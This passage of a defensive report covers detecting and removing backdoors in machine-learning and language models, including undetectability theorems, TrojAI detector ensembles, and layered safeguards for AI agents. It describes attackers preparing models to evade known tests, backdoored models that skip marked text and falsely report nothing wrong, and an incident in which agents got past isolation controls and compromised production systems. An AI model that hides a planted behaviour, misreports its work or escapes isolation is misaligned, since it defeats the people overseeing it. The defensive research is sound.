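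> best chance of winning ≈ max(1/2, 1 − c × VC(F) × ε)

Here c stays between two fixed positive numbers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If the tampered function differs from the original on one input in a million, VC(F) × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it differs on one in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

The defender wins by training replacements for the suspect function. She labels a small sample of inputs with the suspect function and trains a replacement on them to predict the answer on the input she was given. If ε, the fraction of inputs with altered answers, is one in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 will contain no altered answers at least 80% of the time, and the prediction will then reflect the original function. She repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the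 suspect function's answer.

This fails when the class is too flexible. If F can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use only those inputs and change one answer. The result is still a member of F, so the defender can learn nothing about the changed answer from the other 999.

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the theorem would guarantee success only against extremely rare changes. The best prediction method used in the proof also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a model that large.

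### Is defending easier than learning?

An efficient defender needs a faster way to train the replacements. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists if ε is small enough and an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples. The learning must be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the learned function makes few errors. The proof uses the same majority vote as before, with the efficient algorithm making the predictions.

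A class of functions can be easy to defend even if it is impossible to learn. One example is a class of functions whose answers look like independent coin flips. Nobody can learn one from examples, because the answers seen so far give no information about the next. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a tampered function that is close enough to the original. The proof gives every program access to a shared random function, and the result has only been conjectured for ordinary efficient programs without one.

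Decision trees are a more natural example of a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can count the questions used to reach the answer and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the tampered version gives a different answer on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger must then pass through about 20 questions or more in either the original or the tampered tree before reaching an answer. A random input passes through that many in the original tree less than about 0.1% of the time, so a long series of questions is strong evidence of tampering. The check takes no more computation than running the tree once.

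Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function reached its answer. They also give an example that would defeat a simple version of it. Two logical formulas differ on only one input, yet in the tampered formula, every combination of inputs to each component occurs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for components in a rare state would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that almost never switches on. The same problem could affect detectors that check each part of a neural network separately for unusual activations.

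### When even the trigger does not help

The game has a cryptographic counterexample that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same output, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation of this kind exist, no efficient defence works for the class of polynomial-size circuits (roughly, all programs that run in a reasonable time). The defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even though she has the complete program and the trigger. The tampered program needs to differ from the original on only one input.

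The original program in the proof contains a secret key, and its answers look random to anyone who does not have that key. The tampered program gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The defender cannot tell whether an answer is right, because obfuscation stops her from extracting the key. With the original key, she could check easily. A defender who can examine how someone built a model may therefore detect tampering that a defender with only the finished model cannot.

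### Removing a behaviour without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a planted behaviour without knowing whether it is there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The obvious method is to discard the model and train a new one, so any other method is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than retraining.

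The idea comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and someone may have planted a wrong answer for 37 + 45. The user can avoid asking for that sum directly by picking a random number, such as 80. She asks for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. Then she asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, the correct answer.

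None of the three questions is the one she cares about, and the random number makes them hard to predict. If the program is wrong on 15% of questions, the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. She can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models. Their methods need only black-box access and don't assume that the supplier is honest. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a sample of labelled examples. The crucial assumption is that the task's correct answers follow a pattern simple enough to rebuild from random questions.

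One theorem applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of n variables and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded, convex region. To check the model's answer on a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at pairs of random points, each pair on a straight line with that input. She extrapolates from each pair to estimate the answer at the suspicious input, then takes the median of these estimates. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answers on a few chosen inputs has little effect on the median, because the random points will rarely hit those inputs.

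The number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of inputs, whereas learning the function from scratch would take more examples as n grows. But the method loses accuracy. To guarantee an answer within δ of the true one, the model must nearly always be accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 inputs, an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is nearly always within 1/2,000 of a unit. The attacker can still control where the answer falls within the permitted error. A refined version reduces the loss of accuracy and prevents systematic bias, if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

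Another theorem shows how to build a complete clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of strong patterns, as they do in shallow decision trees. Any accurate model has to contain those patterns, whatever else the attacker put in. The defender queries the model to find these patterns, then measures their strength again using trusted data.

A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. This can neutralise triggers that make only small changes to the input. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a trigger that makes a larger change, or make the model misbehave on everything near a chosen input.

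The assumption about the task is the main difficulty for language models, because nobody has a simple formula for the right response to a request for code or advice, and a user usually cannot reconstruct it from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might eventually work on real systems.

### What this means for today's language models

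The black-box theorem applies to any model, including large language models. If one-way functions exist, a customer who can only query a model cannot get a general guarantee from testing that it has no hidden behaviour, however many queries she sends.

White-box access is more useful, because no undetectability theorem yet covers a practical language model. The closest result uses obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call that approach far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs. The other white-box theorems require a first layer of random weights that training does not change, whereas training normally changes a language model's first layer along with the rest.

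*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains why the 2022 proof does not carry over directly to pre-trained deep networks. The proof compares tampered weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. A change in one layer of a deep network also has to pass through the others. Several constructions from 2026 apply to modern image classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that the two they discuss depend on different assumptions and on weaker forms of undetectability.

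The theorems also don't cover the ordinary fine-tuning used to plant most of the behaviours in the experiments described earlier. An attacker gets a cryptographic guarantee only by building a model to meet a theorem's conditions. Someone who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples has no such guarantee, and many tests have detected models made that way.

The theorems rule out a test that works for every model an attacker could build. A defender may get further by restricting what the supplier can do, for instance by requiring a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure. The attacker in the 2022 white-box result uses the right data and the right algorithm, so the check must also cover the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that the client could supply these numbers, or that several independent servers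 could generate them together.

Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. The method also suits only a client who already knows exactly how to train the model and is paying for computing power. Most organisations that get a language model from a supplier also rely on the supplier's expertise.

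## How much protection do several safeguards give together?

No test described so far is reliable enough to use alone. The usual answer in security is defence in depth, which combines several safeguards that fail for different reasons, so that when one misses a problem, another may catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on different models.

### Combining imperfect tests

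Suppose a defender has three tests, and each misses 30% of tampered models. If the misses are independent, only 2.7% of tampered models (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If all three tests miss exactly the same models, 30% still get past, the same as with one test.

Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. For two tests that each have a miss rate of m, with a correlation of ρ between their misses:

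> joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each test misses 30% of tampered models (m = 30%), two independent tests together miss 9%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they together miss 19.5%, so the second test reduces the miss rate by only half as much as an independent one would.

The defender also has to decide what to do when tests disagree. Suppose each of the three tests wrongly flags 10% of clean models, and their errors are independent.

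| Rule for rejecting a model | Tampered models missed | Clean models rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one test raises an alarm | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two tests raise an alarm | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three tests raise an alarm | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The first rule misses very few tampered models but rejects more than a quarter of clean ones. The last rule almost never rejects a clean model but misses more than twice as many tampered ones as a single test.

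### When almost every model is clean

Most alarms are false when tampering is rare, as the earlier example of 1,000 downloaded models showed. Suppose attackers had tampered with 100 of 100,000 public models, and the weight detector that Zeng and colleagues built kept its detection rate of 91.4% and false-positive rate of 9.7%. It would catch about 91 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9,690 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have been tampered with.

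A defender can work out the effect of further alarms with odds:

> odds of tampering after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Here each alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by about 9.4. If one model in 1,000 is tampered with, one alarm raises the probability of tampering to 0.9%. A second, independent test with the same error rates raises it to 8%, and a third to 46%. But only 76% of tampered models would set off all three alarms, so a defender who required all three would miss the other 24%. Among models that pass the first test, about one in 10,500 would be tampered with.

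The odds can be multiplied like this only if the tests' false alarms are independent, and those of TrojAI's detectors often weren't. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in each of 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had misjudged. In nine rounds, such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models.

In a round on the sentiment of reviews, 36 of the 252 clean models were misjudged by at least half the teams, and half of those 36 had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. That dataset may have encouraged natural trojans, or it may have been too different from the data the detectors had learned from. In either case, a second detector could easily have made the same mistake as the first.

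### What TrojAI found when it combined detectors

Reese and colleagues report two studies of ensembles, which combine the outputs of several detectors into one verdict. As early as 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among 11 about 92%.

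The first study covered TrojAI's first nine rounds. The researchers treated every submission as a separate detector and kept the 5 to 20 best in each round. They trained a program to combine those detectors' confidence scores into one. They tried a weighted sum, which could give unhelpful detectors no weight, and a more flexible method called support vector regression.

Their measure was cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A perfect detector scores zero, and one that always gives a 50% probability of tampering scores 0.69. The table shows the results on models held in reserve, with the lowest loss in each round in bold.

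| Round and task | Best single detector | Weighted sum | Flexible method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, images | 0.225 | **0.221** | 0.258 |
| 2, images | **0.383** | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | **0.171** | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | **0.247** | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment | 0.241 | **0.152** | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment | **0.296** | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | **0.188** |
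| 8, answering questions | **0.399** | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, several language tasks | **0.391** | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble won in five of the nine rounds. In two cases, an ensemble scored worse than 0.69, the score a defender would get by answering 50% every time. The comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. But even if a defender had chosen the single detector that did best on the earlier test models, ensembles would have won only five rounds.

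On those earlier test models, an ensemble had won all nine rounds. But the programs that combined the scores had apparently learned from the same models, so the test favoured them. Between those models and the reserved ones, the best single detector's loss changed by an average of 14%, compared with 51% for the weighted sum and 60% for the flexible method. Reese and colleagues concluded that the single detectors were more reliable.

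They suspect that the ensembles overfitted by learning details of particular models rather than general signs of tampering. They also suggest that the detectors were too similar. Many were successive versions of one team's work, and the average correlation between two detectors' confidence scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. These correlations can't go into the formula above, which needs correlations between misses. Two detectors that were always right would also agree completely.

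The second study gives better support for combining detectors. It used random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. It trained each forest on the test models and then applied it to the reserved ones.

| Detectors in the ensemble | Loss, round 3 | Loss, round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Team A only | 0.295 | None eligible |
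| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

Combining detectors from different teams reduced the loss by 36% in round 3 and 27% in round 6, compared with the best single-team ensemble. The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times on random subsets of the models. The method of combining detectors also mattered. In round 6, both ensembles from the first study had done worse than the best single detector, but the random forests did better.

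A few dissimilar detectors provided most of the benefit of the full set. The researchers chose them by grouping detectors that ranked models similarly, taking one from each group, and then removing those that contributed little. In round 3 they also restored some balance between the teams. The final selection in that round had five of the 17 eligible detectors and did almost as well as all 17. The round 6 selection had four of seven and did slightly worse on average than the full set, but it avoided the full set's occasional very poor results.

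The second study covers only two rounds, with small models and no adaptive attacker. It shows that detectors from different teams can correct each other's mistakes on ordinary tampered models, but leaves open whether they would do so on models prepared to evade all of them.

### What overfitting does to a joint miss rate

Individual detectors overfitted as well. In round 4, Reese and colleagues compared each submission's loss on the training models with its loss on hidden ones. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. Another team's last submission improved in the same way.

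Small errors of this kind multiply when a defender combines tests. Suppose she measures a miss rate of 30% for each of three tests on the models she used to tune them, but the true rate on new models is 50%. Even if the tests are independent, all three will miss 12.5% of the time, nearly five times the 2.7% she expects. She therefore needs new models to measure the individual tests, and more new models to measure the combination.

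### Why a low joint miss rate does not stop an adaptive attacker

Each of these miss rates is an average, but an adaptive attacker needs only one model that passes every test. If the attacker can run the same tests privately, even a joint miss rate of 2.7% gives little protection. Among 100 models that each have an independent 2.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

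In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem with defences against altered images. They examined three combined defences. Two joined components designed to work together, and the third joined three independent components. An adaptive attacker got past all three with only slight changes to the images. The researchers concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one.

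*ATHENA* (2020) gives more reason for optimism about large and varied ensembles. In its defence, many classifiers each see a differently transformed version of the input and then vote. Two or three transformations rarely worked against every kind of attack, but those in larger and more diverse sets could compensate for each other's weaknesses. This finding is about varied attacks, not an attacker who prepares for the whole ensemble. Both works also study altered inputs rather than altered models, so they are only a guide to what might happen with planted behaviours.

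For an attacker who knows one of two tests, the relevant calculation is:

> P(passes both) = P(passes test 1) × P(passes test 2, given preparation against test 1)

Suppose an attacker can prepare a tampered model so that it always passes test 1, and test 2 misses 30% of tampered models that haven't been prepared this way. If the preparation has no effect on test 2, the attacker passes both tests 30% of the time, so test 1 adds no protection even if the two tests are independent on unprepared models. If the preparation makes test 2's reading more abnormal, so that it misses only 5% of prepared models, the attacker passes both tests 5% of the time.

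Two tests are usefully independent when hiding a planted behaviour from one makes it harder to hide from the other. Russinovich found this conflict between his probe and attention tests in some models, but his experiments don't establish that it is unavoidable. Even without such a conflict, a second test can help by forcing the attacker to do more work or accept a less reliable planted behaviour.

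### How to choose tests that fail for different reasons

A defender can look first for tests that use different kinds of access, such as questioning the model, comparing weights and monitoring activations. Westphal and colleagues' results suggest that two probes reading the same activations are a much weaker combination.

Tests that need different kinds of access to a model can still rely on the same assumption. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT work in different ways, but both work best when a trigger produces a fixed output, so running both would not help much against a narrow political loyalty. The method that trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model might be better to combine with the scanner, because the two did well on different kinds of trigger. Nobody has yet tested them together.

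If a defender tunes every detector on tampered models from one research group, all the detectors may learn that group's habits. TrojAI's results support using detectors from separate teams, and Yan and colleagues' experiment is a reason to include models with both lighter and heavier training than usual in the tuning data.

It also helps to keep some tests, or their inputs, unpublished, and to withhold detailed results from a supplier who can submit revised models. Because secrecy has the limits described earlier, a private test should add to the others rather than replace them.

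These criteria are only guesses about which tests will complement each other, but a defender can check them by running both tests on the same tampered models. If each test misses 30 of 100 models and the misses are independent, about nine models should escape both tests. If 19 or 20 escape both, the correlation between the misses is about 0.5. To learn about adaptive attackers, the defender can run the second test on models prepared to evade the first and see whether it misses more or fewer of them than usual.

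Adding a test can also make the final judgement worse. In AuditBench, some extra tools distracted the auditing agent and lowered its success rate. A defender needs to decide in advance how much weight to give each result, rather than just giving an auditor more evidence.

### Safeguards that still work when detection fails

NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications so that harmful outputs can do less damage. This helps even if nobody finds the planted behaviour.

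Developers can add some protection before there is a model to test by collecting training data from vetted sources and checking that it hasn't changed. NIST describes a simple method for datasets of web links, where an attacker might buy an expired domain and replace its content. The dataset's publisher provides a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and the developer checks the downloads against these fingerprints. This detects later changes, but not poisoned text that was there when the publisher made the fingerprints.

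Filtering the data has a similar limit. According to NIST, filters work better when an attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and poisoned text may be very hard to find in a very large collection. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a tiny fraction of the training data. Filtering also can't stop a supplier or insider from changing the weights directly.

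A developer can limit the influence of poisoned data without finding it by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and having the models vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models vote for one label and 10 for another. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part of the data, so an attacker would need to corrupt at least 15 models to remove the majority. The models' independence comes from how the developer divides the data. The method suits small classifiers better than large language models, because few organisations could afford to train 50 large language models.

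A recipient can also try to remove a planted behaviour without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues describe Selective Amnesia, which deliberately makes a classifier forget both its normal task and any planted one, then teaches it the normal task again from a small set of clean examples. They judge such methods by a measure called fidelity:

> fidelity = (fall in trigger success / trigger success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

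If a method reduced a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 85.5%, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The trigger would still work about one time in five, which could be enough for an attacker. Reese and colleagues found Selective Amnesia promising but consider complete removal an unsolved problem, and a defender cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

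Permissions are among the most important safeguards for models that act as agents. Zeng and colleagues point out that an agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit to its weights, limit how much harm it can do, because a short command can download a much longer program. They recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. An agent that can only read one folder and write a draft cannot send the company's passwords to anyone, even if someone has tampered with it.

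Isolation puts a boundary around the agent, for example by running it on a separate machine with no general internet access, but it can fail too. In July 2026, according to Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for those tests, and nobody had planted the behaviour. Still, the incident is a good reason to keep valuable credentials out of even an isolated environment.

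Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging an agent's commands, file changes and network calls. Logs cannot stop the first harmful action, but they may let someone notice it, limit the damage and work out what triggered it. If the developer has kept the training data, investigators may be able to trace the behaviour to the examples that caused it, a process NIST calls poison forensics.

A person can stop a harmful action if the system asks for approval before it runs a command, changes a file or sends data outside. This works best when actions are rare and easy to understand. A reviewer who approves hundreds of routine commands a day will probably read them less carefully, and many reviewers would not recognise a subtle security flaw in code that otherwise works.

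These controls are much less useful against a behaviour that does harm by leaving something out. Russinovich's models skipped marked text and reported that nothing was wrong. Doing this needs no special permissions and leaves no suspicious command in a log. A company that uses a model to screen contracts or code would need another way to check the model's answers, such as having a person or an unrelated model examine a random sample of the documents.

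### What current guidance recommends

Reese and colleagues say no single safeguard is sufficient. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on the inputs and outputs of a running model, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated team or certification body to test models before deployment.

Microsoft's recommendations also cover how people download and use models. Zeng and colleagues want model repositories to display each model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and to warn that an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. They tell users not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety, and advise vendors to test their agent platforms with deliberately tampered models. Such testing is particularly useful because it shows whether permissions and monitoring contain the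 damage when every earlier test has failed. Separately, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues report in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

NIST's more specific guidance, a Cyber AI Profile that applies its general cybersecurity advice to AI, was still a preliminary draft in early 2026, open for comment until 30 January. According to the National Law Review, NIST urges organisations in the draft to keep an inventory of their models, agents, datasets and permissions, and to verify where data came from as rigorously as they verify hardware and software. Without an inventory, a company may not know which products use a model that someone later finds was tampered with, although the inventory itself doesn't detect tampering.

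NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and then an outline for fine-tuning predictive AI, a category that includes classifiers but not chatbots. Comments on that outline were due by 13 February 2026.

Organisations that responded to NIST's request for advice on securing agents mostly wanted controls that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. Their most common requests, listed in Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), include narrow credentials for each agent, fixed rules that software enforces outside the model, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and more human oversight for riskier tasks. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. An agent whose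 planted behaviour has been triggered may never break into anything, because it already has permission for its actions.

Other agencies give similar advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend layered defences for agents and warn against giving them broad or unrestricted access. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners list hidden backdoors as a risk and recommend trusted sources, digital signatures, a register of verified model versions and regular performance tests. These checks are sensible, but a model can pass them all and still contain a planted behaviour.

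### Costs and false confidence

Every safeguard requires computing power, time or data. NIST notes that one type of classifier for recognising tampered models needs thousands of specially trained example models before it can be used. Reese and colleagues add that reducing false positives often takes more complex methods, which may be too slow for real-time use. Clean data for testing or repairing a model can also be expensive, especially in fields such as medical imaging.

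One way to save money is to run a cheap test on every model and an expensive one only on the models it flags, much as Keenan and colleagues suggest for checking inputs. If a repository has 1,000 models, one of them tampered, and an AI agent needs two hours to audit each, auditing them all would take 2,000 hours. If the repository first ran a quick detector with the same error rates as Zeng and colleagues' detector, about 98 models would need the full audit, and those audits would take less than 200 hours. But the two tests together would miss at least as many tampered models as the quick test alone.

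The drawback of restricting agents is that it makes them less useful. If a person has to approve 200 actions a day and spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take 100 minutes. Organisations will be tempted to remove that step once a model has passed several tests and worked well for a few months. But a model with a planted behaviour that is rarely triggered would look exactly the same during those months as a model without one.

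The main objection to relying on layers is that they can tempt a company to give its agent more access. Suppose a company has one test with a 30% miss rate and gives its agent access that could cause at most $1 million of damage. If the model is tampered with and the trigger arrives, the expected loss is $300,000. The company then adds two tests, calculates a joint miss rate of 2.7%, and feels safe enough to grant access that could cause $5 million of damage. It now expects a loss of $135,000. But if the tests share weaknesses and the true joint miss rate is 15%, the expected loss is $750,000, which is more than it was with one test.

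The extra tests reduced the miss rate in this example, but the damage came from trusting them too much. It is safer to set an agent's permissions assuming that its model may have been tampered with, even after it passes the tests. The company can then treat any new test as extra protection, and rely on it more only after measuring how well it catches models designed to evade the other tests.
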